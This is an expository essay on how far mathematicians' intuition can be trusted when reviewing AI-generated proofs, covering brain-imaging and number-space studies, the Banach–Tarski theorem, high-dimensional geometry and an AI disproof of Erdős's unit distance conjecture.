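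Lakoff and Núñez also conclude that mathematics exists only in human minds. Gold objected that how people come to understand a mathematical fact is separate from what makes it true. She thought their theory could even help platonists, who believe that mathematical objects exist independently of us and have struggled to explain how we could know about them. Lakoff and Núñez replied by repeating that the embodied mind creates mathematics. A reviewer doesn't have to settle that dispute, but she needs Gold's distinction, because the true belief that 3 + 2 = 2 + 3 and the false belief in a slowest-growing series may both come from metaphors.

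### Four seconds in a brain scanner

In their reply, Lakoff and Núñez insisted that conceptual metaphors are mental mechanisms that researchers can observe. If so, evidence from brains and behaviour should be relevant to their theory.

For *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally qualified humanities specialists. Each participant heard 72 statements about advanced mathematics and 18 about nature and history, and had four seconds to classify each as true, false or meaningless. A third of the statements fell into each category. The mathematicians classified 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the others correctly. The humanities specialists did equally well on the nature and history statements, at 64%, but classified only 37% of the mathematical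 ones correctly, when guessing would have given 33%.

The mathematicians in Amalric and Dehaene's study were much better at detecting nonsense than falsehood. Their *d′*, a measure of how well someone can tell two things apart, was above 2 for meaningful against meaningless statements but below 1 for true against false ones. With a *d′* of 2, a person with no bias towards either answer is about 5 times as likely to flag a bad statement as a good one. With a *d′* of 1, they are about 2.2 times as likely. So if every sentence in an AI system's proof makes sense, a mathematician's quick reaction to a single claim may be very weak evidence of whether it is true. She has more to go on when she reads a whole proof, whereas the study presented statements without any argument and used ones that participants were unlikely to know by heart.

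When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they used a network of parietal, temporal and frontal brain areas that was largely the same for algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. In both groups, simple sums and the sight of numerals activated areas that overlapped with this network, which hardly overlapped with language areas. The result held when Amalric and Dehaene left out every statement that referred even indirectly to numbers.

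This fits the idea that advanced mathematics grows out of a basic sense of number and space. It doesn't show that mathematicians think in metaphors, because the same brain area could process a numeral and a theorem in quite different ways. Amalric and Dehaene doubt that number is the sole or even the main foundation of advanced mathematics. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari pointed out that comparing experts with non-experts can't show what training does. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to beginners to see what changes.

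Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children through early schooling. They collected 149 scans of children aged five to eight listening to sentences about arithmetic, geometry and other subjects. The brain network that responds to mathematics was present before the children started school. Over the next two years, parts of it responded more strongly to mathematics and spread into neighbouring tissue. Education also seems to integrate new kinds of number with familiar ones. Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026), in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, found that brain responses to fractions and whole numbers form a single map, organised partly by size.

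The network doesn't depend on sight. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, found a similar network in blind mathematicians. This rules out the simplest version of the bodily theory, in which mathematicians rely on remembered sights. It doesn't rule out versions based on other bodily experience, because blind people also collect objects and walk along paths.

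The separation from language is less certain. *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network*, a study of 30 undergraduates, linked performance in algebra to brain areas that process meaning. *Math on cortex* says the role of those areas in mathematics is still debated, and suggests that it may depend on the task's length and complexity. Findings about brain activity during a four-second judgement may therefore not apply to someone reading a two-page proof.

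### Do numbers pull people left and right?

Other researchers have tested whether people link single digits to positions in space. In cultures that read from left to right, people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, even when they only have to judge whether the number is odd or even. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect, and it has replicated well.

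A bolder claim has not held up in replication. In 2003, Martin Fischer and three colleagues reported that seeing a small number shifts people's attention to the left, so that they notice a dot on that side sooner. In an experiment with ten participants, the effect was as large as 23 milliseconds. Colling, Szűcs and colleagues repeated that experiment with 1,105 people in 17 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report on Fischer, Castel, Dodd, and Pratt (2003)* (2020). The average effect was 0.24 milliseconds, and it went in the predicted direction half the time, as expected by chance.

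The original team responded in *The unbearable lightness of attentional cuing by symbolic magnitude* (Fischer et al., 2020) by pointing to other experiments that connect numbers with space. In *What the Attentional-SNARC and its (null) replications can and cannot tell us* (2023), Cipora and Nuerk agree that those experiments support a connection. But they no longer accept that it is automatic, because it seems to appear only when a task makes people think about what the numbers mean.

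Even the reliable SNARC effect may not come from a number line in the head. In one experiment that Colling and colleagues describe, people who had memorised a list of fruit and vegetables responded faster with the left hand to items from early in the list, so any remembered order might produce the effect. But Roth, Caffier and colleagues (2025), in *One and only SNARC*, tested 500 people in two experiments and found that a number's actual size matters as well as its place within the current set, which suggests that people bring some lasting association to the task.

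Hoffmann, Mussolin and colleagues (2014) found in *The Impact of Mathematical Proficiency on the Number-Space Association* that, among 95 students, those who were better at arithmetic had weaker SNARC effects. This is the reverse of what one might expect if skilled mathematicians relied on associating numbers with space. Most studies find no relationship, according to *A gifted SNARC*. So people do connect numbers with space, but there is little sign that this makes them good at mathematics. These experiments also use small whole numbers, so they can't show whether people understand infinity through a metaphor.

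### How practice changes what feels obvious

A sense of small quantities doesn't turn into arithmetic by itself. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* gives the example of the Pirahã and the Munduruku, two Amazonian peoples whose languages lack a developed numeral system and who have no exact arithmetic. If even 4 + 3 depends on what a culture teaches, intuitions about infinite sets must depend on it much more.

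Terence Tao, the mathematician who spoke of a "smell" in bad proofs, describes three stages of this learning in his essay *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*. Students first work informally, from examples and pictures. They then learn to do everything by precise definitions and come to distrust their pictures. In the third stage, which Tao calls post-rigorous, mathematicians return to intuition that formal work has corrected, and they can turn it into a rigorous argument when they need to. Tao thinks the purpose of rigour is to remove bad intuitions and sharpen good ones.

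The semicircles show how this could work. A student who thinks of a limit as the last stage of a process sees nothing wrong with swapping the limit and the length, until she works through the example and finds that the swap fails. Over the next few years, she meets other swaps, and each time she learns from a proof or counterexample whether the swap is allowed. Eventually a swap in the middle of a proof may bother her before she can say why. She still can't see an infinite process, but she can see arguments about infinite processes, and she has learned to recognise a pattern in them. This would also explain how Simon's account of intuition can apply to mathematics.

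William Thurston, who transformed the study of three-dimensional spaces, stressed that mathematicians think about the same thing in many ways. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he lists several ways to understand a derivative, including as the slope of a curve, as a speed, and as the best linear approximation to a function near a point. These agree in simple cases but differ in how they extend to harder ones. Nobody can picture a slope for a function of a thousand variables, but the best linear approximation still makes sense. Someone who knows several of these ideas can also check them against one another, and may feel uneasy when a claim fits one but not the rest. Thurston thought people are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but quite good at detecting its weak points.

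In his book *Mathematica*, the mathematician David Bessis recommends deliberately retraining intuition: when a calculation contradicts a first impression, people should keep examining why the impression seemed right until it changes. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who calculates that the ball costs 5 cents may still think of 10 the next time. If she pictures the $1.10 as two balls and a dollar, 5 cents comes to mind instead.

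Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, contrasts "official math", the formal derivation of theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the mental techniques that mathematicians actually use and rarely discuss. He says he knew one of his own theorems was true as soon as he thought of it, and that the hard part was sensing that "something like" it should exist and finding the right definitions. He wrote a proof of that theorem, and a later book by others supplied much of the groundwork he had left out. He also says he never wrote down his best theorem, although its proof felt obvious, so that case shows only how certain a mathematician can feel.

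All three were unusually successful, and they are describing their own minds. People whose equally vivid intuitions kept turning out wrong are less likely to write influential essays about them. Still, the process they describe meets the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition, at least where mathematicians find out fairly soon whether they were right. A mathematician who only skims papers and never checks her impressions gets much less of this training.

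### Where the sense of wrongness should fail

If Lakoff and Núñez are right, a mathematician would tend to miss errors that fit a bodily metaphor. She might accept a proof that treats a limit as the last stage of a process, or one that picks the "slowest" member of an infinite family without showing that there is one. She would also tend to distrust correct results that contradict physical experience, such as the Banach–Tarski theorem, which implies that a ball can be split into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the same size as the original. Her colleagues would be prone to the same mistakes because they have similar bodies, so checking her intuition against theirs would add little.

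Amalric and Dehaene's results suggest that quick judgements would fail on false but meaningful statements in every branch of mathematics tested, and that this weakness has nothing to do with metaphors.

Tao's and Thurston's accounts suggest that the mistakes a mathematician misses depend on what she has practised. A specialist in analysis, the field that deals with limits, should notice an invalid swap of limits but might overlook an equally bad step in algebra. She should also be worse at catching mistakes that people don't make, because nobody has corrected her on them. Tao observes in his essay that experienced mathematicians often make small slips, but their intuition keeps the main argument sound. A reader used to such papers may learn to forgive small slips and trust the overall plan, which could mislead her about an AI proof with tidy details and a mistaken plan.

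An experiment could help separate the effects of metaphor and practice. Researchers could show analysts and algebraists the same short proofs, some of which swap limits incorrectly, and ask for an immediate reaction. If the metaphor persists regardless of training, both groups should miss most of the invalid swaps. If practice corrects it, the analysts should catch more of them without flagging more of the correct proofs. The algebraists would also need proofs with errors from their own field, to check whether the analysts are just better at finding mistakes in general.

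## Testing a claim that contradicts spatial intuition

Suppose an AI system's proof relies on the Banach–Tarski theorem, which states that one solid ball can be split into pieces that slide and turn to form two balls of the same size. Most reviewers new to the theorem would feel sure that it is false, but Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski published a proof in 1924. Raphael Robinson later showed that five is the smallest number of pieces that works. A reviewer would be wrong to reject the AI's proof because of this claim. She would also be wrong to decide that her sense of space is useless in mathematics, because her objection rests on an argument and she can find out which part of it fails.

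### A rotation that removes a point

The theorem is about infinite sets of points, which don't always behave like solid objects. *The Banach-Tarski Paradox* (Wahlberg, 2022) starts with a simpler example. The set contains a point on a circle and every position that point reaches after a turn of one radian (about 57°), two such turns, and so on forever. No two of these positions coincide, because no whole number of radians makes an exact number of full circles. Turning the whole set by one radian moves each point to the next position and leaves the first position empty. The rotation alone has removed a point from the set, and turning the set back restores it.

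One point has no length, so nothing of any size has appeared or disappeared. To double a ball, mathematicians need a set that grows much more when they rotate part of it, and they use two rotations to get one.

### Two rotations that never cancel out

Let *a* turn a ball about a vertical axis through its centre, and let *b* turn it about a horizontal one. Both use Wahlberg's angle of about 37°, whose cosine is 4/5. Let *a*⁻¹ and *b*⁻¹ be the same turns in reverse. A string such as *ab*⁻¹*a* stands for a series of turns, performed from right to left. We exclude strings that put a turn next to its own reverse, because the two cancel.

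The proof requires that different strings always give different rotations, which makes the rotations a "free group". Each turn corresponds to a 3 × 3 matrix with entries such as 4/5, −3/5 and 1, and multiplying the matrix by 5 gives whole numbers. For a string of *n* turns, multiplying by 5ⁿ does the same. If the string brought the ball back to its starting position, every entry would be 0 or 5ⁿ, and so divisible by 5. But following the remainders after division by 5 from one turn to the next shows that at least one entry always has a remainder. For *ab*, for example, the entries include 16 and −12. So no string brings the ball back. Two different strings can't give the same rotation either, because following one with the reverse of the other would then bring the ball back. *A Free Group of Rotations of Rank 2* (2022) describes a computer-checked version of this step.

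Now sort the strings into four groups by their first letter, leaving aside the empty string, which means "do nothing". Take the group that begins with *a*⁻¹ and put an *a* in front of each string. The *a* cancels the *a*⁻¹, leaving whatever came next. That could begin with *a*⁻¹, *b* or *b*⁻¹, or be empty, but it couldn't begin with *a*, since *a*⁻¹*a* would already have cancelled. One extra turn has therefore changed the *a*⁻¹ group into all the strings that don't begin with *a*. Together with the *a* group, these make up the complete set. The two *b* groups make a second complete set in the same way. If *F* is the set of all strings and *S*(*a*) is the set of those that begin with *a*, then

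$$F = S(a) \cup a\,S(a^{-1}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = S(b) \cup b\,S(b^{-1})$$

We can include the empty string by moving it into the *a* group, along with *a*⁻¹, *a*⁻¹*a*⁻¹ and all the other strings that contain only *a*⁻¹. The four groups then contain every string exactly once and still make two complete sets.

### From strings to a ball

The next step transfers this doubling to the surface of the ball. Applying the strings to any point on the surface gives an infinite family of points. Any two families are either identical or share no points, so the families divide up the surface. If we choose one point from each family, we can reach every other point by applying exactly one string to exactly one chosen point, so that string can serve as the point's label.

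The surface now splits into four pieces according to each label's group. Turning the *a*⁻¹ piece by *a* makes it cover everything outside the *a* piece, so those two pieces form a complete surface, and the two *b* pieces form another in the same way.

There are infinitely many families and no rule for choosing a point from each, so the proof uses the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, for any collection of separate non-empty sets, there is a set containing exactly one element from each. Every patch of the surface, however small, contains points from all four of the resulting pieces, so they look nothing like slices of an orange.

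The labelling fails for points on the axis of one of the rotations, because that rotation leaves them in place and so gives them more than one label. These points are few enough to put in an endless list, so the trick with the marks on the circle works here too. A suitable extra rotation moves all of them to new positions every time it is repeated, which lets the surface with these points be rearranged into the surface without them, and back again. The argument extends to the solid ball by joining each surface point to the centre with a line that moves with the point. These lines cover everything but the centre, which the circle trick also supplies.

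Repeating the process produces any number of balls, and Banach and Tarski proved that a pea can in this sense become a ball the size of the Sun. Wahlberg credits Felix Hausdorff with the original doubling, which he presented ten years before Banach and Tarski.

### The assumption that every piece has a volume

The reviewer might object that each piece has a volume, moving a piece doesn't change it, and the volume of the whole is the sum of the volumes of its parts, so the pieces of one ball can't make two.

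This argument is valid. *The Banach–Tarski Paradox and Amenability* (2011), a set of lecture slides, uses it to prove that doubling is impossible wherever every set has a size that adds up across separate parts and stays the same when the set is moved. Tarski proved the converse, that every set can be given such a size wherever doubling is impossible. Since the ball can be doubled, one of the objection's premises must be false.

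To see which, try to give areas to the four pieces of the surface. Let the whole surface have an area of 1, and call the areas of the pieces *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. (The troublesome points on the axes have no area, so they make no difference.) Then

$$p+q+r+s=1 \qquad p+q=1 \qquad r+s=1$$

Adding the last two equations gives a total of 2, which contradicts the first. No four numbers satisfy all the equations, so the pieces can't all have areas. The same reasoning applies to the volumes of the pieces of the ball, so the false premise is that every piece has a volume.

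This premise is easy to miss because every piece anyone has ever cut has a volume, as does every shape that engineers or physicists normally describe. The theorem therefore can't be used to double a ball of gold.

Some people blame the axiom of choice for the theorem, which can't be proved from the other standard axioms of set theory. But in the same paper, Banach and Tarski also used the axiom to prove the seemingly obvious fact that no polygon can be rearranged into a larger polygon that contains it. If they had rejected the axiom for its strange results, they would have had no proof of this fact until 1949, when Anthony Morse proved it without the axiom. Wahlberg thinks that people who blame the axiom overlook other assumptions, such as that space consists of points and that infinite sets exist. The marks on the circle depend on both of these assumptions but not on the axiom of choice.

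### Why nobody can double a disc

The reviewer's objection is correct in the plane. Banach proved in 1923 that every set of points in the plane can be given an area that adds up over finitely many pieces and doesn't change when the set moves. Given that premise, the rest of her argument rules out doubling a disc.

The difference comes from the way movements combine. If you turn a sheet of paper by 30° about one point and by 50° about another, then undo the first turn and then the second, the angles cancel and the sheet has only slid. Two slides have the same result in either order, so some long strings of turns cancel even though no turn is next to its reverse. Therefore, no two movements in the plane can behave like *a* and *b*. John von Neumann showed that when movements combine in this way, every set can have an area.

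He also found that a square can be doubled if its pieces can be sheared (slanted without changing their area) as well as moved rigidly. So the objection to doubling a flat shape depends on both the number of dimensions and the requirement that the pieces move rigidly.

### Balls and cubes in many dimensions

The pieces in the Banach–Tarski theorem are so strange that a reviewer may never meet anything like them. She is much more likely to meet a claim about ordinary balls and cubes in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because statistics and machine learning routinely use such spaces. A point in *n* dimensions is a list of *n* numbers. The ball of radius 1 contains every point whose squared numbers add up to 1 or less.

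It might seem that this ball should get bigger with every added dimension. To calculate its volume, *V*ₙ, fix the first two numbers, so that they describe a point in a disc at a distance *r* from the centre. The remaining numbers then fill a ball with *n* − 2 dimensions and a radius of √(1 − *r*²). Adding up these smaller balls over the whole disc gives

$$V_n=\int_0^1 V_{n-2}\,(1-r^2)^{(n-2)/2}\;2\pi r\,dr=\frac{2\pi}{n}\,V_{n-2}$$

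Going from dimension *n* − 2 to dimension *n* therefore multiplies the volume by 2π/*n*. This factor is greater than 1 up to *n* = 6 and less than 1 after that. The volume peaks at about 5.26 in dimension 5 and falls to about 0.026 by dimension 20.

| Number of dimensions | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of a ball of radius 1 | 3.14 | 4.19 | 5.26 | 2.55 | 0.026 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
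| Share of a ball within 5% of its surface | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 99.4% |
| Radius of a ball wedged between unit balls | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 2.16 | 3.47 | 9 |
| Typical cosine between random directions | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The peak in volume is less meaningful than it seems, because the dimension where it occurs depends on the unit of length. Comparing volumes in different dimensions is like comparing square metres with cubic metres, and for a ball of radius 2 the peak comes at dimension 24. The ball's share of the smallest cube that contains it doesn't depend on the units, and it falls from 79% in two dimensions to 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. It falls because nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume is in its corners, where the ball doesn't reach.

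In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Shrinking an *n*-dimensional ball to 95% of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.95ⁿ, so the outer 5% of the radius contains 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the volume. If an orange's peel is 5% of its radius, the peel makes up 14% of the orange. In 100 dimensions, it would make up over 99%. The intuition that a thin layer is a small part of the whole depends on *n* being small.

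The oddest of these results concerns a cube with sides of length 4. Each corner holds a ball of radius 1, touching the nearest faces and the neighbouring balls, and another ball fits snugly in the gap in the middle. In two dimensions, four discs surround a small one with a radius of 0.41. It seems obvious that the middle ball must stay inside the cube in any number of dimensions, since the corner balls surround it.

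But the centre of each corner ball is 1 away from the middle of the cube in every dimension, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is √*n* away overall. The middle ball extends to the surfaces of the corner balls, so its radius is √*n* − 1. In four dimensions it is as big as the others. In nine its radius is 2, so it touches the faces of the cube, and from ten dimensions on it sticks out through them. In nine dimensions, the centre of a face is only 2 from the middle of the cube but 3 from the centre of the nearest corner ball, which leaves plenty of room. The reviewer pictures the corner balls closing off the faces, which they roughly do in the dimensions she can draw.

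### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two directions are perpendicular when the cosine of the angle between them is 0. We can represent two random directions in *n* dimensions by arrows of length 1 and rotate the space so that the first arrow lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the second arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's *n* coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because its direction is random, so each square is 1/*n* on average. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√*n* in size, positive or negative. This is 0.58 in three dimensions and about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, where the typical angle is within two degrees of a right angle.

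This matters for claims about the inside of neural networks, which represent a word or an image as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Researchers treat the list as a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and look for directions that correspond to concepts. Suppose an AI system reports that a network's directions for "honesty" and "politeness" are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, and concludes that the network has learned to separate them. In 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random would be about as close to perpendicular, so the finding is no evidence that the network learned to separate them. A reviewer who imagines arrows in a room may miss this, because a right angle there looks deliberate.

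She could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a cosine of 0.2 as negligible. In three dimensions, 80% of random pairs have a cosine at least that far from zero, but in 1,000 dimensions only about one pair in six billion does. Random pairs may still be the wrong comparison, because a network's vectors may all point partly in the same direction. She would do better to compare the 0.2 with the cosines of many unrelated pairs from the same network.

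### Do mathematical monsters discredit intuition?

After enough surprises like these, a reviewer might stop trusting her sense of space altogether. Hans Hahn argued that mathematicians should do so in *The crisis in intuition*, a lecture he gave in Vienna between the wars. Karl Weierstrass had found a continuous curve so jagged that it has no tangent anywhere. Giuseppe Peano had shown that a moving point can pass through every point of a square. L. E. J. Brouwer had divided a map into three countries so that all three meet at every point of every border. Hahn concluded that intuition is "a wholly unreliable guide" even in elementary geometry, and that proofs should do without it.

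His examples show that intuition can fail, but not how often, because they leave out the cases where it succeeds. They also aren't a random sample, since mathematicians build many such objects on purpose. But familiar objects may not be typical either, as Pogonowski (2021) points out in *Domestication of Mathematical Pathologies*. Almost all functions have no tangent anywhere, although the ones people normally work with do.

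In a message about his draft paper *Intuition vs Monsters*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1998) instead saw Weierstrass's and Peano's curves as counterexamples that show which hypotheses a theorem needs. On this view, such curves correct an intuition without discrediting it. For example, a curve of finite length *L* has no area, because about *L*/*ε* discs of radius *ε* are enough to cover it, and their total area, about π*Lε*, can be made as small as you like by shrinking the discs. Peano's curve can have area because it is infinitely long. The intuition that curves have no area was right for curves of finite length, a condition people had never needed to state.

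Feferman saw "no obvious way" to treat the Banach–Tarski theorem like this. In his reply, *Feferman's draft paper "Intuition vs Monsters"*, the logician Stephen Simpson (1998) offered one. If two solids are made of the same finite set of pieces, and the pieces have volumes, then the solids have equal volumes. The theorem shows that the condition that the pieces have volumes can't be left out. Simpson guessed that Feferman objected to treating solids as mere sets of points, and Feferman had asked whether "pieces of solids" are natural objects. Simpson's answer is enough for a reviewer, because she then knows which condition to look for. Feferman's doubt is a useful warning that a familiar word such as "piece" may have a much wider meaning in a proof than in everyday speech.

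The two men also discussed a version of the paradox, by Randall Dougherty and Matthew Foreman, that uses only open sets, which always have volumes. Those pieces of one ball can be rearranged, without overlapping, to come as close as you like to every point of two balls. They don't fill the two balls, so no volume is created. Simpson's condition holds here, and the surprise comes from a different assumption, that a set which gets close to every point must fill the space.

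Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for his work on fractals, thought that training could make Hahn's examples intuitive. *In Search of Intuition* (Chudnoff, 2019) compares the two views, agrees with Mandelbrot, and uses David Hilbert's version of Peano's curve to explain how. A point moves through a square for one minute, spending each quarter of the minute in a different quarter of the square. It moves through each of those quarters in the same way, and through each of their quarters, without end. Any point of the square lies inside a series of shrinking squares, which correspond to shrinking stretches of time, so there is a moment when the moving point is exactly there. Nobody can picture the finished curve, but it no longer feels impossible that a curve could fill a square.

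Chudnoff notes the irony that Hahn explained his examples so clearly that readers could see for themselves why they were true. Hahn ended by calling intuition a force of habit, and predicted that unfamiliar geometries would come to feel natural if children learned them at school. His case is therefore strongest against untrained intuition. Chudnoff's definition of intuition also includes insights that take a lot of work to reach, whereas a reviewer's gut reaction has to come quickly. Following Hilbert's construction once may change the reviewer's mind about that curve without making them better at judging the next strange claim.

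### Tracing an objection to its assumption

Until she has had that training, a reviewer can treat her reaction as an argument with a missing premise. When a claim about space seems impossible, she can

1. name the assumption that makes it seem impossible;
2. test that assumption in one, two and three dimensions, where she can draw or list the cases;
3. calculate a case beyond three dimensions; and
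4. change the claim's conditions one at a time to see which of them does the work.

Suppose an AI system makes two claims about 1,000-dimensional space. The first is that the space can contain 50,000 directions with every two between 78° and 102° apart. The second is that it can contain 50,000 directions with every two at least 91° apart. The reviewer feels that both are impossible because the space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and she assumes that a few degrees of leeway can't make room for many more.

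In low dimensions, her assumption looks sound. With angles between 78° and 102°, the maximum number of directions is one on a line, two in a plane and three in ordinary space. With angles of at least 91°, the maximum is two, three and four. The four directions in space can point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, about 109° apart. If she stopped here, she would reject both claims.

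A calculation for 1,000 dimensions shows that the claim is true for the range from 78° to 102°. If she chooses 50,000 directions at random, the chance that the angle between a given pair falls outside this range is about 3 in 100 billion. There are about 1.25 billion pairs, so the expected number outside the range is about 0.04. At least 96% of random choices would therefore have no such pairs, which means a suitable set of directions exists.

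Random choice doesn't work for angles of at least 91°, because about half of all pairs are less than 90° apart. That alone doesn't rule out a cleverer choice. But suppose there are *N* such directions, and draw each as an arrow of length 1. Put the arrows end to end, and the square of the distance from start to finish is *N* plus the cosines of all the pairs, with each pair counted twice. The cosine of 91° is about −0.0175, and a square can't be negative, so

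$$0 \le N - 0.0175\,N(N-1)$$

This gives *N* ≤ 58. In any number of dimensions, at most 58 directions can all be at least 91° apart, so the claim is false.

The two claims differ because the number of directions that fit depends on which angles are allowed. If every angle must be exactly 90°, the limit goes back to 1,000. Leeway on both sides of 90° makes room for far more directions, because positive and negative cosines can balance out. With leeway only above 90°, all the cosines are negative and add up, however close to zero each one is. The reviewer's assumption about leeway was wrong, but she was right to reject the claim about 91°. Even if she had found the flaw in her objection, she would still have needed a proof before accepting that claim. If the AI system's proof started with random directions and then nudged every pair slightly further apart, she should ask it to justify the nudge.

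## Weighing experts' shared belief that a mathematical claim is true

A reviewer who doubts a claim about balls or directions can trace her doubt to an assumption and test it. This is harder when she doubts an AI system's result because experts have believed the opposite for decades. She may not know their reasons, and their agreement can seem like better evidence than her own intuition. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that most specialists believed. Nine mathematicians then wrote about the result, and several tried to explain why people had expected the conjecture to be true.

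### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

Erdős found that a grid does better with a longer distance. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². By Pythagoras's theorem, a point in a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting every direction. That makes about 8*n* pairs, and shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 puts each pair exactly one unit apart. The trick works because 65 is 5 × 13, and both of these primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by 17, the next such prime, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. A larger grid has room for longer distances and so for more primes, but the number of primes grows slowly. With the best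 choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant *C*. Since log log *n* grows without limit, the exponent gets closer and closer to 1. Mathematicians write this kind of growth as *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do better than that.

Nobody came close to proving it. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so no three points can all be at distance 1 from the same two points. Erdős used this to show that the number of pairs is at most a constant times *n*^(3/2). In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter reduced the exponent to 4/3, and nobody has reduced it since.

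### A counterexample from larger number systems

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof gives an arrangement of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

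Erdős's grid and the new arrangements both represent points as numbers. The grid point (*a*, *b*) becomes the Gaussian integer *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces Gaussian integers with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, in which each number has several versions. For example, *a* + *b*√5 has a second version, *a* − *b*√5. In the fields the proof uses, each number has *f* versions (not counting mirror images), and each version is a point in a plane.

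The construction has four steps:

1. Collect the numbers of a certain kind whose versions all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre.
2. Find special numbers *u* whose versions all have size exactly 1.
3. Add *u* to any number *x* in the collection. Every version of *x* moves by exactly one unit, so unless *x* was near the edge, *x* + *u* is in the collection too.
4. Keep only one version of each number. The result is a set of points in an ordinary plane, with *x* and *x* + *u* one unit apart.

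The number of points is at most *A*^*f*, and twice the number of pairs is at least *B*^*f*, where *B* is larger than *A* and neither depends on *f*. Therefore

$$\frac{\log(2\times\text{pairs})}{\log(\text{points})} \;\ge\; \frac{\log B}{\log A} \;>\; 1$$

As *f* increases, the number of points grows without limit, but the ratio never sinks towards 1 as it does for the grid.

The hard part is finding enough special numbers. They come from primes that factorise further in the larger system, as 5 becomes (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) among the Gaussian integers. Each factorisation offers a choice, and the number of possible combinations multiplies. Erdős in effect kept one number system and used more and more primes. The new proof keeps the same primes and uses larger and larger systems, in which each prime has more factors. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed the theory that supplies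 these systems.

In Alon and colleagues' worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) chose the fields more carefully and proved that some arrangements have more than *n*^1.014 pairs. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) reports that Tseng later obtained an exponent of about 1.0316.

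### Why the conjecture seemed true

Erdős always said he believed the conjecture, and Noga Alon heard him mention the problem in many lectures. But Erdős also hedged. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, notes in the *Remarks* that Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for either a proof or a disproof, and later $500. Erdős also wrote that the bound would be "very difficult to prove" if it was true.

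Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, had thought that somebody would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture, because Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved another conjecture that follows from it, that *n* points always have almost *n* different distances between them. The implication comes from counting pairs. If *n* points have only *m* different distances between them, some distance must occur at least *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*) times among the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Rescaling the points makes that distance 1. If the unit distance conjecture is true, at most *n*^(1+o(1)) pairs can be one unit apart, so *m* must be at least *n*^(1−o(1)).

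Confirming a consequence of a conjecture is evidence for the conjecture, but the evidence is weak if the consequence would probably hold anyway. By Bayes' rule, learning that the consequence holds multiplies the odds on the conjecture by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the consequence would hold if the conjecture were false. Someone who thought Guth and Katz's result was 80% likely to hold even if the unit distance conjecture failed should therefore have multiplied their odds on the conjecture by only 1.25 when the result was proved.

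The same reasoning applies to the decades in which nobody found a better arrangement than the grid. Here *q* is the probability that nobody finds a counterexample if one exists. According to Bloom, finding this one required a good mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring and know enough about infinite towers of fields. If the chance of all this happening in 80 years was 10%, the lack of a counterexample multiplied the odds that the conjecture was true by about 1.1, though it probably felt like much stronger evidence.

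Anyone who did look at other number fields may have found the results discouraging. Will Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more points from it. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that an infinite sequence of fields would give a better one.

Other ways of measuring distance also provided evidence for the conjecture. OpenAI's announcement mentions work by Matoušek, and by Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, which showed that in a certain sense most of these other distances obey it. But ordinary distance is atypical because its unit circle has the equation *x*² + *y*² = 1, which ties it to sums of squares and so to number theory, and the counterexample depends on that connection.

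Some other unproved claims have better evidence. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In the blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) justifies believing it with a plausible model that treats the primes as if they were random. The model implies Goldbach's conjecture and agrees closely with computer calculations. If the model were badly wrong, the calculations would probably have shown it, so *q* is small.

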